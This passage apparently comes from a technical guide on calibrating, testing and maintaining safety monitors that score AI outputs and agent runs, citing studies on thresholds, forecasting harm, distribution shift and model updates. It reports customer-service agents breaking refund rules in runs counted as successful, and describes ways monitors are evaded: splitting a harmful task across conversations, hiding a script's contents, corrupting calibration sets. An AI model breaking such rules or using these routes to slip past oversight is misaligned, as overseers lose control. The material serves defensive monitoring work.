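$$D=\max_t \frac{\mu_t-s_t}{\sigma_t}.$$
4. Choose $h$ so that a fraction $\alpha$ of these outputs have a $D$ above it, and set the threshold at each step to $\lambda_t=\mu_t-h\,\sigma_t$.

If $h$ is 3 and the spread is 0.10 at step 1 and 0.05 at step 10, the thresholds in the example are 0.50 and 0.80. A score of 0.75 then raises an alarm only at step 10.

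An output falls below this band at some step exactly when its $D$ is above $h$. The band is therefore a single threshold on the rescaled score $(s_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$, and conformal risk control or the exact binomial bound can set it from the larger part of the calibration set. The smaller part can't be used to set the threshold, so for a 5% budget at 95% confidence, the operator needs about 85 safe outputs instead of 59.

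Setting a separate threshold for each step is simpler but doesn't account for how false alarms add up over a run. Liu and colleagues tested both this method and a band for the whole run on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Balanced accuracy, the average of power and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was 74% with the band and 62% with separate thresholds, although the separate thresholds raised alarms earlier.

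#### Results for robots, and what text would require

Park and colleagues compared the band with a single threshold set from successful runs. They tested two robot models, OpenVLA and π0, on ten simulated household tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over false alarm budgets of 15%, 20% and 25%.

| Robot model | Tasks | Single threshold | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | used in training the monitor | 85.0% | 85.2% |
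| OpenVLA | new | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| π0 | used in training the monitor | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| π0 | new | 70.3% | 89.2% |

The band made almost no difference for OpenVLA but a large difference for π0. Park and colleagues also report accuracy weighted by the share of successful runs. If that share was 84% in the tests, as it was for π0 overall, the two measures imply that on the familiar tasks the band raised power from about 54% to 83% and lowered false alarms from about 8% to 5.5%. The gain in power therefore didn't come from a looser threshold. However, each of the three repetitions had only about 17 failures on those tasks.

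For text, the same step number would have to correspond to a similar stage in different outputs. That is plausible for solutions to one kind of problem but doubtful for open conversation, where the subject can change at any turn.

Output length would also have to be fairly predictable. Liu and colleagues got better results when they aligned runs by the share completed instead of the number of steps (74% against 65% for OpenVLA). That share is unknown during a run, so they estimated it by dividing the current step by the average length of successful runs. If safe responses average 200 tokens, the last 1,800 tokens of a 2,000-token response would fall beyond the end of such a band.

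Park and colleagues extend short runs by repeating their last score. With text, the average at late steps would then come mostly from responses that had already finished. Schirmer and colleagues note that a single threshold doesn't need calibration outputs of every length. Before using a band, an operator could plot the scores of safe outputs by step, since a band adds little if their average and spread hardly change.

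### Learning from the history of a run

Some failures consist of steps that each look reasonable. *PrefixGuard* describes a customer service agent that tries to restore a phone's picture messaging. The agent repeats several repairs but never changes the network mode, which is the fault. In another run of the same task, the agent checks the network mode and succeeds. The monitor raises an alarm at step 13 of 20 in the failed run.

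This monitor works on the events of a run, not on a verifier's scores as the test by Sadhuka and colleagues does. It turns each step into a record of the action, the tool and the result, and assigns the record to a mixture of 16 or 32 learned event types. A recurrent network then updates a fixed-size summary of the run so far and estimates the risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. The monitor makes no calls to a language model while the agent works.

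The network learns from finished runs that each have only a final label. When it is trained to predict failure within three steps, the last four steps of each failed run are labeled dangerous and all other steps safe. When it is trained to predict failure at any later point, every step of a failed run is labeled dangerous.

The monitor still uses a threshold alarm. In the terms used here, it takes the lowest safety score of each successful calibration run and sets one threshold by the same ranking argument as conformal risk control. With a nominal 10% budget, average power across prediction ranges was between 56.1% and 93.0% on four sets of agent tasks. The table shows results for the shortest and longest prediction ranges. "Run left" is the share of a failed run that remained when the monitor raised the alarm, counting missed failures as zero.

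| Tasks | Power, within 3 steps | Run left | Power, any later failure | Run left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 51% | 3.5% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks with written guides) | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

Predicting further ahead gave much earlier alarms but usually reduced power somewhat. Averaged over all ranges, 15% to 39% of the run was left at the alarm, compared with 3% to 12% for four older methods. The advantage over the older methods was more in timing than in power. One of them, which measures how unusual the mix of actions is, caught every failure on three of the four sets, but with at most 8% of the run left.

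The false alarm rate sometimes exceeded the budget. On τ²-Bench, all 18 trained versions of the monitor exceeded it, and the rate reached an average of 13.1% for one prediction range. Those versions shared one calibration set and one test set, so a single unlucky split could have affected them all.

*PrefixGuard* tested the benefit of memory by comparing the recurrent network with a simpler one that kept no running summary. Memory raised the area under the precision-recall curve on WebArena (by 2.4 points) and SkillsBench (0.5), but lowered it on τ²-Bench (2.4) and TerminalBench (1.8). Part of that loss came from the event types, because a recurrent network that received the full step records did better on all four sets. Together, the two comparisons put the effect of memory alone at about +2.8 points on WebArena, +1.9 on SkillsBench, 0 on τ²-Bench and −0.5 on TerminalBench. The whole monitor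 beat the best older method, a recurrent network that received only the tool's name and status, by 12 to 22 points, so fuller records of each step probably mattered more than memory.

Memory helped more in Park and colleagues' robot tests, where it raised balanced accuracy from 77% to 84% for OpenVLA and from 74% to 89% for π0. Without memory, their monitor receives only a description of the robot's current action, whereas a verifier that rereads the whole conversation at every turn already has the earlier context.

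The main drawback is the amount of training data needed. *PrefixGuard* used between 4,233 and 24,077 runs per task set, including thousands of failures. Every test task also appeared in training, so the results don't measure performance on new tasks or new agents.

### Forecasting harm before it appears

A verifier that scores only the text written so far can't raise an alarm until something in that text is harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, but they are likely to follow.

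Their verifier, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the rest of a response is likely to be. To create the training labels, Kavumba and colleagues cut a response off at many points and had four language models write four continuations from each. A guard model rated each completed response for harm, from 0 to 1. If $r_m$ is the rating of continuation $m$, the label for that point is the average over all 16:

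$$\hat v=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} r_m.$$

If 12 continuations are clearly harmful and four clearly harmless, the label is 0.75, which corresponds to a safety score of 0.25. Labeling this way avoids marking a harmless first word as harmful just because the response later became harmful. Once trained, StreamGuard makes its estimate directly from the text, without generating continuations.

Kavumba and colleagues tested it on 813 unsafe responses in which the first harmful sentence was marked. An alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. The comparison system, Qwen3Guard-Stream, learned to find the point where a response becomes unsafe. Both models in the table have 8 billion parameters. The last column shows results on a separate set of safe responses that resemble unsafe ones.

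| Verifier | On time | Late | Missed | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict setting) | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard caught about 24 more of the 813 responses, with almost the same false alarm rate on the separate set. But in 91% of the responses, the first sentence was already harmful. The test therefore gives little evidence about responses that turn harmful after a long harmless start, where a forecast should be most useful.

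Even a perfect forecast causes some false alarms. If 75% of the continuations from an opening are harmful, an alarm at that point also stops the 25% that would have been safe. When Kavumba and colleagues used the worst of the 16 ratings as the label instead of the average, on-time alarms rose to 95.1%, but the share of safe responses flagged also rose, to 6.8%.

The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. When only a small Llama model wrote them, 93.8% of alarms were on time, compared with 85.9% for a small Qwen model. The forecasts are likely to be too pessimistic for a generator that refuses more often than the models used in training.

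Most of the computation happens before deployment. Labelling 100 points in one response takes 1,600 continuations, but labelling about every eighth token worked nearly as well as labelling more densely. In tests, the streaming verifiers took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a forecast to cancel false alarms. A streaming verifier might flag the phrase "how to overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses. When FreoStream's verifier flags a token, the same model with additional trained weights summarises what is likely to come next, reasons about the whole text and gives a second verdict. The system blocks the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe", as in two-stage checking.

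Adding this second verdict cut wrongful refusals of sensitive but harmless requests from 28.7% to 7.2%, while successful attacks rose from 12.0% to 12.5%. The comparison removed the forecast and the reasoning together, so the improvement may come as much from the reasoning as from the forecast. Each alarm can require up to 1,024 tokens of extra text. The model keeps generating its response during this check, so a user could see harmful text before the second verdict unless the application holds it back.

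### Combining several signals

A second verifier can catch failures that the first one scores as safe. An operator can raise an alarm when either score is too low, raise one only when both are, or merge the scores into one number with a single threshold. Merging keeps calibration simple because one false alarm budget covers the whole monitor, but any learned weights need their own training examples.

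How much a second score adds depends on whether the two verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose each has normally distributed scores, with safe and unsafe means $d$ standard deviations apart, and the two scores have correlation $\rho$ within each group. Averaging them keeps the distance between the means but multiplies the variance by $(1+\rho)/2$. The new separation is therefore

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}.$$

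The example verifier above has a $d$ of 2 and a power of 64% at a false alarm rate of 5%. Adding an equally good second verifier gives the following results.

| Correlation | Separation | Power at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 2.11 | 68% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 64% |

Two guard models trained on similar data may well be closer to the bottom of this table than the top, because they may wrongly flag the same refusals.

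Liu and colleagues' robot monitor shows the effect in practice. Its detector scores the current camera images, while its predictor estimates the situation after the robot's next planned movements and scores that. In one test with OpenVLA, the detector and predictor each had a nominal false alarm budget of 15%.

| Alarm rule | Failed runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 45 of 75 (60%) | 14 of 75 (19%) |
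| Predictor only | 58 of 75 (77%) | 13 of 75 (17%) |
| Either one | 62 of 75 (83%) | 21 of 75 (28%) |
| Both | 41 of 75 (55%) | 6 of 75 (8%) |

The detector missed 30 failures and the predictor missed 17. They missed 13 of the same failures, compared with about 7 if their misses were independent. This overlap is expected because the predictor uses the detector's summary of the images and its final scoring layer. The false alarms also overlapped, which kept their total down.

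Compared with the predictor alone, the "either" rule caught four more failures and raised eight more false alarms. A looser threshold on the predictor might have achieved the same. Liu and colleagues also averaged results over several budgets in four combinations of robot model and tasks. The main benefit of the "either" rule was earlier alarms. On a measure that rewards them, it beat the better of its two parts by 0.6 to 2.5 points in all four combinations, but in one combination its balanced accuracy was lower than that of either part.

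Gao combined the visible text with the generator's activations, which are its internal numbers. On a set of high-stakes requests, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.957, but the monitor caught only 64% of the cases when its threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms. On predicting refusals, the AUROC was 0.935 and the monitor caught 72%.

Gao also points out that activations can't add information to the complete text, because the generator computes them from that text. A probe on them can still help if it extracts something that a practical text classifier misses. Activations improved detection at low false alarm rates in two of Gao's four settings. A signal from another source, such as a log of what a command changed, could add information that the text lacks.

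### Harm outside the verifier's view

If a kind of unsafe output produces the same sequences of verifier scores as safe outputs, any rule that uses only those scores flags both at the same rate. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate then catches 5% of those unsafe outputs, whether it uses one threshold, a band or the full history. Adding a second signal helps only if that signal differs between those unsafe outputs and safe ones.

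The labels can also hide failures. *PrefixGuard* checked 265 customer service runs that the benchmark counted as successful against five written rules, such as sending refunds only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. The agent had broken at least one rule in 21 of them. A monitor trained only on final results would treat those violations as normal behaviour.

A user can also split a harmful task across separate conversations. They might ask for a list of a company's staff in one, a message in the style of its IT department in another, and a login page in a third. Each request has innocent uses, and a monitor that starts over with each conversation never scores the three together. The operator could link conversations by account and score them as one unit, but that would need a stricter threshold, and an attacker could open several accounts.

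An agent's output may be harmful because of something the text only mentions. A command to run a script may give the script's name but not its contents. If the verifier doesn't receive the contents, its score is the same for a harmless script and a destructive one with the same name.

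## Testing the monitor and keeping its threshold valid

The guarantees above cover only outputs like the calibration examples, so the operator has to measure the false alarm rate and the power at the threshold in use, on the outputs the monitor receives. The operator has to do this before acting on alarms, and again when the traffic or the models change.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

AUROC equals the average power over all possible false alarm rates:

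$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 \text{power}(f)\,df,$$

where $\text{power}(f)$ is the power at the threshold that gives a false alarm rate of $f$. An operator with a 5% budget can use only the thresholds with $f\le 0.05$, and these contribute at most 0.05 to the total. The rest comes from thresholds that the operator will never use.

Two hypothetical verifiers show how much this can hide. Verifier A scores every unsafe output above 5% of safe outputs and below the other 95%. Verifier B scores 90% of unsafe outputs below every safe output, but its scores for the remaining 10% have the same distribution as its scores for safe outputs.

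| Verifier | AUROC | Power at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0% |
| B | 0.95 | 90.5% |

Real detectors can behave much as A does. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. On one family of attacks, the MTK detector had an AUROC of 0.942. It caught 11% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 5.4%, but all of them at 7.6%.

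Gao's monitor for high-stakes requests caught only 64% of them at its 5% setting, despite an AUROC of 0.957. Another monitor, for agents following malicious instructions, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at its 5% setting and only four at its 10% setting. Part of the gap between the AUROC and the share of cases caught arises because Gao computed the AUROC on single attempts but counted alarms over ten attempts at a task. Two other monitors on the same tasks had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant for 10%.

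Choosing between monitors by AUROC can favour the worse alarm. Gao retrained one monitor to rank well only at false alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of cases instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results when he tried this, and a version aimed at 5% caught 57% of cases instead of 72%, so the example shows only that AUROC and the share of cases caught at a given setting can disagree.

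### Why a monitor fails its test

Gao separates three causes of poor results, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Typical result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | No valid threshold, or a false alarm rate far below the budget | More safe calibration examples |
| Overlapping scores | A false alarm rate near the budget, but low power | A better verifier |
| Changed data | A false alarm rate further above the budget than chance explains | Examples from current traffic |

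A shortage of safe examples probably explains part of the 64% result. Gao had only 69 safe requests for calibration, so the exact bound allowed no false alarms among them. The resulting threshold flagged 0.7% of safe requests in the test. The monitor might have caught more with a threshold that actually flagged 5% of safe requests, but Gao would have needed more safe examples to set that threshold with confidence.

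The monitor that predicted refusals had a different problem. It missed 22% of the cases, even though its false alarm rate with 372 safe requests for calibration was 9.1%, close to the 10% budget. Some safe and unsafe requests had similar scores, and using more of the data for calibration didn't solve this.

To tell changed data from bad luck, an operator can calculate how many false alarms to expect. Suppose the threshold flags $k$ of $n$ safe calibration outputs. If $m$ new safe outputs come from the same source and all the outputs are independent, the number of false alarms among them follows a beta-binomial distribution with parameters $m$, $k+1$ and $n-k$. Its average is

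$$m\,\frac{k+1}{n+1}.$$

For one of the agent monitors, $n$ was 100, $k$ was 4 and $m$ was 75, so the expected number of false alarms was 3.7. The monitor raised 14, which would have a probability of 0.17% if nothing had changed. The calibration and test sets contained different user tasks, and the scores of safe runs evidently differed between them.

### Changed traffic

Curated prompts can be a poor substitute for real ones. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. They then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real chatbot users. The table gives the lowest and highest false alarm rates across four language models.

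| Detector | What it uses | False alarm rate on real prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | The model's internal activity, compared with reference prompts | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| Linear probe | The model's internal activity | 12.4% to 19.8% |
| GradSafe | Gradients, which measure how the model's weights would change in training | 7.8% to 30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | Internal activity related to refusals | 2.6% to 9.8% |
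| Windowed perplexity | How predictable the text is | 12.2% to 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could produce a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, but most results were higher. MTK also raised fewer false alarms when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on an equally small sample of ToxicChat, so sample size doesn't explain the difference. MTK gave the curated prompts safer scores than real ones. Its reference set included other Dolly prompts, which may have made the curated ones look especially safe.

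Setting MTK's threshold on real prompts brought the false alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but also reduced power. With Llama-2, average power over twelve families of attacks fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, though the original threshold had a false alarm rate of nearly 24% on ToxicChat. With false alarms limited to 1%, no detector that uses the model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

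Separately prompted verifiers have the same problem. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked seven models that read text and images to label inputs as safe or unsafe, and used the label's probability as the score. They set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on the training part of UnsafeBench, a set of labelled images. The false alarm rates averaged 5.4% to 6.0% on its test part, depending on how they chose or combined prompts, and 16.2% to 17.4% on a second benchmark, which pairs images with questions.

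Weng and colleagues also corrected the probabilities with labelled examples from the first benchmark and set the thresholds again. The corrected scores gave better probability estimates on the second benchmark, but the false alarm rates there were still 17.4% and 19.5%. Better calibrated probabilities therefore don't replace a check on current traffic.

The most direct evidence for text classifiers is the comparison mentioned earlier, in which thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless messages flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless messages from another collection. The rise is smaller than in the jailbreak study, but it would still double or triple the reviewers' work.

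The normal range of a signal can also differ between ordinary tasks. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) by measuring how often the model accepts words proposed by a smaller model. Acceptance is high for structured tasks but lower and more variable for summaries, so a threshold set on one task can be wrong for another. Even on summaries, the AUROC was 0.874. *SpecGuard* therefore recommends setting the threshold on representative traffic instead of training a new detector for each task.

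### Changed models

A model update can make a threshold wrong even if users' requests stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of language models to flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a newer version and kept the probe and threshold.

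The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058, the largest AUROC change from any update.

A monitor can also start raising too few alarms, which is harder to notice because it produces fewer complaints. After one update of a Mistral model, the false alarm rate fell by about 95%, but power also fell, from 74% to 37%, even though the AUROC barely changed (0.978 to 0.973).

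A shift in all the scores can cause such changes without affecting the ranking. Suppose safe scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With one score per prompt, the false alarm rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 1% rate requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. If an update lowers every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 below the new mean, and the false alarm rate is 15%. Unsafe scores have fallen by the same amount, so the AUROC is unchanged.

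In practice, the spread of harmless prompts' scores changes as well as the mean. Shire and Kim predicted the new false alarm rates from both changes. In their second group of tests, 90% of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rate, compared with 73% when they used only the change in the mean.

Recalculating the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in the first group of nine tests. This only requires running the prompts through the updated model and needs no new labels.

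Setting a new threshold doesn't necessarily restore the probe's power to detect harmful prompts. In the worst case above, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update, it caught 79% with the old threshold and 35% with the new one. The apparent improvement came entirely from flagging more prompts, both harmful and harmless.

### What carries over to an external verifier

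Much of this evidence concerns detectors that read prompts or the generator's internal activity. An external verifier that reads only text scores a given output the same after the generator changes, so the size of the rise in Shire and Kim's tests does not predict the size of any rise for such a verifier.

Replacing the generator can shift the distribution of the verifier's scores even if the verifier stays the same, because the new generator may write longer answers, refuse in different words or make less obvious mistakes. Changing the verifier is closer to what Shire and Kim tested, since the same text can then get a different score.

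These changes also differ in whether old labels remain useful. Shire and Kim could reuse their labels because a harmless prompt stays harmless after the model changes. An output monitor's labels apply to responses, so the new responses that a new generator produces need new labels.

| What changed | Which examples to use | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier, its prompt or its software | Stored outputs, scored again | No |
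| The generator or its standing instructions | New outputs from the new generator | Yes |
| Users, topics or languages | Recent outputs | Yes |
| The definition of "unsafe" | Stored outputs, if they are still typical | Yes |

When failures are very rare, the operator can treat a random sample of new outputs as safe, which avoids most of the labelling needed to estimate the false alarm rate. Measuring the monitor's power still requires labelled unsafe outputs from the new generator.

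Even small edits to a verifier's prompt count as changes. Weng and colleagues reworded theirs in 15 ways that kept the task and labels the same. The standard deviation of the probability of "unsafe" across wordings, averaged over inputs, was 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. They also cite Safety-Flag, a benchmark of text moderators, in which paraphrasing the policy changed false alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points.

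An operator who often retrains the verifier can convert its raw scores to a fixed scale, so that other systems can keep their thresholds after an update. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method that fits a new conversion for each release, using only scores from harmless examples. On the resulting scale, a threshold of 0.5 always corresponds to a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and 0.7 to 0.01%.

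Berlin tested one fraud detector on 139,315 legitimate credit card transactions. With a target false alarm rate of 0.1%, the actual rate was 0.1005%. The test data came from the same source as the calibration set, so the result doesn't cover a series of releases, changing traffic or several scores per output. For a threshold alarm, the operator would fit the scale to the worst score of each safe output.

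### How quickly a change becomes visible

A monitor's errors can grow without producing any warning. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried to detect changes without labels, using four text classifiers that included Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The detector compares the latest 100 scores with 100 earlier reference scores. It measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions,

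$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{recent}}(x)-F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of scores that are at most $x$. A value of $D$ above a set limit signals a change.

In tests with windows of 100 or 200 scores, this method detected 87% of the changes. With windows of 100, detection took 40 inputs on average. But the reference prompts were harmless and most of the later ones were harmful, a much larger change than would occur in most services. Leong also found that false warnings became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic unless the limit was set on representative traffic.

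A general comparison of scores also flags harmless changes. Shire and Kim applied a similar test to stored prompts before and after updates, at many layers of the models. It flagged 97% of the cases where the false alarm rate had doubled or halved, but also 46% of the other cases. Counting false alarms on the same prompts flagged 94% of the damaging cases and 11% of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged 2% of the damaging cases.

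The number of alarms in live traffic is another signal that takes no extra work to collect. In the service with 1 unsafe response in 10,000, almost all of the 10,089 alarms a day are false. If that total doubles, almost certainly either the false alarm rate has doubled or the service is under attack, and reading a sample of the alarms would show which. A loss of power would be hard to detect this way, because the total would fall by only 90 even if the monitor stopped catching unsafe responses altogether.

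Labels can reveal such losses, but slowly. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that sort users' requests and act only when confident enough. They simulated a decline by turning a small share of confident correct answers into errors. Their monitor labelled 5% of the traffic and looked for a change at 40 checkpoints. When 2.5% of the answers had become errors, it detected only 11.3% of these shifts within 2,000 probes.

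Random variation makes a rise in the error rate slow to detect. Suppose the rate rises from its normal 5% to 7.5%. With 100 labels, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, about as large as the rise. The operator would need about 680 labels for the rise to equal three standard errors. If people label 5% of outputs, collecting that many labels takes about 13,700 outputs.

Operators can't always repair a decline they detect. Priye and colleagues wanted at least 90% of the answers their system acted on to be right. After 5% of confident correct answers had become errors, resetting the threshold with fresh labels restored this share to 91%, but the system then acted on only 52% of requests. After 10% had become errors, no threshold met the requirement. When that happens, the operator has to replace or retrain the verifier.

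### A maintenance procedure

#### Run the monitor without acting on it

The operator starts with a shadow run, in which the monitor scores live outputs and records its alarms but stops nothing. The run should last at least a week to include normal variation in traffic. It should use the exact verifier, prompt, scoring interval and threshold planned for deployment. Reviewers then label a sample of the alarms and a random sample of the other outputs.

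The shadow run should also count missing and invalid scores, because some faults look like normal results. Leong found that reasoning models used as verifiers could use up their token limit before giving a score, and the software then recorded a default value. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and two other models gave no valid scores in 100 attempts each. For half of o3's replies to be valid, the limit had to be 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with added attack text. A test on short, harmless prompts could therefore miss this fault.

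After the monitor starts stopping outputs, the generator can still finish a small random sample of flagged text responses without showing them to the user, so that reviewers can label the complete versions. An agent's actions must be completed in a sandbox, since they could do real damage.

#### Check the false alarm rate on known safe outputs

The operator keeps a set of safe outputs that played no part in choosing the threshold and counts how many raise an alarm. Berlin gives a rule for the size of this set. To measure a false alarm rate $p$ to within a relative error $r$, with about 95% confidence, the operator needs roughly

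$$n\approx\frac{4}{r^2p}$$

safe outputs. Measuring a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000.

A smaller set is enough to detect a large change. With a false-alarm budget of 1% and 2,000 safe outputs, the operator expects at most 20 false alarms on average. A sensible rule would be to investigate at 31 or more. If the true rate is still 1%, about 1.3% of checks reach that count. If the rate has doubled to 2%, about 94% do.

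Rescoring the same outputs with an unchanged verifier gives nearly the same scores, so repeating this check adds little unless the verifier may have changed. The check is worth running regularly when another company hosts the verifier, because that company could update it without notice. The operator needs fresh outputs to detect changes in the traffic.

#### Audit outputs that raised no alarm

The monitor in the million-response service misses ten unsafe responses a day. A random sample of 1,000 responses that raised no alarm has only a 1% chance of including one of them. Finding none is weak evidence that the monitor misses few unsafe responses, because at 95% confidence it could still be missing up to about 3,000 a day.

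Auditors can find more by concentrating on scores just above the threshold. Suppose half of the missed failures are among the 10,000 lowest-scoring responses that passed. Reading 1,000 of these would find one every two days on average, about 50 times as many as a purely random sample. Each failure found then represents ten, because the auditors read a tenth of that group. In general, if an unsafe response $i$ had a probability $p_i$ of entering the audit, the estimated number of misses is

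$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unsafe responses found}}\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

The audit must still include a random sample of higher-scoring responses, because the estimate is unbiased only if every response has some chance of selection. The verifier's confident mistakes remain hard to find by random sampling. A second verifier can screen more responses, and people can check the ones it flags, but it will miss failures that both verifiers score as safe.

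The operator should also keep labelled unsafe outputs in each important category and measure power on them after every change. Shire and Kim experimentally altered model updates so that the probe missed a particular category of harm. In three cases, the AUROC and the estimated false alarm rate did not show the drop in detection, but a test on a separate set of labelled harmful prompts from each category found it every time. They chose this test after seeing the experiment's results, so its success needs to be confirmed on new cases.

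People may also deliberately produce harmful outputs that the verifier scores as safe. A monitor inherits its verifier's weaknesses, as Schirmer and colleagues point out, so power measured on ordinary failures doesn't show how well the monitor detects these outputs.

#### Report results by language and topic

False alarms can be unevenly distributed across types of cases. One of Gao's monitors flagged 2.7% of safe agent cases overall, but 14.3% of those that involved Slack, a workplace messaging application. It raised only two false alarms, both in the Slack cases. Power can also vary widely between tasks, as *PrefixGuard* showed.

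The operator should therefore report both rates, with the number of examples, for each language, main topic and type of task. When there are many groups, some may look worse than they are by chance. If each of 20 groups independently has a 5% chance of this, there is a 64% chance that it happens to at least one. A poor result in a small group is a reason to label more examples from it before changing the threshold.

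#### Decide in advance when to set the threshold again

The operator should repeat the relevant checks, and set the threshold again if either rate has moved too far, after any of these events:

- a new version of the generator or verifier, or an edit to either one's instructions
- a change in how often the verifier scores the output, or in the software that compares scores with the threshold
- a launch in a new language, market or type of task
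- a change in the written policy or in how reviewers apply it
- an unexplained rise or fall in the number of alarms, the distribution of scores or the share of missing scores
- a serious missed failure, or more false alarms on known safe outputs than the agreed limit

The new threshold needs its own calibration examples and a separate test before it replaces the old one. If the system allows it, the operator can apply both thresholds to the same scores for a few days and compare their alarms. This requires no extra calls to the verifier.

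Changing the threshold often also weakens the overall guarantee. If each new threshold has a 5% chance of exceeding the false alarm budget, and the operator sets one every month with independent data, the chance that at least one exceeds it during a year is up to 46%. Lowering the chance for each threshold to 0.4% would keep the yearly chance below 5%, but that requires more safe examples.

The stored calibration examples also need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim corrupted 1% of the 1,000 prompts used to reset their monitors' thresholds, the monitors caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The operator should restrict who can edit the calibration set and keep earlier versions of it. Before using a new threshold, the operator should also check what share of a separate set of unsafe examples the monitor catches with it.
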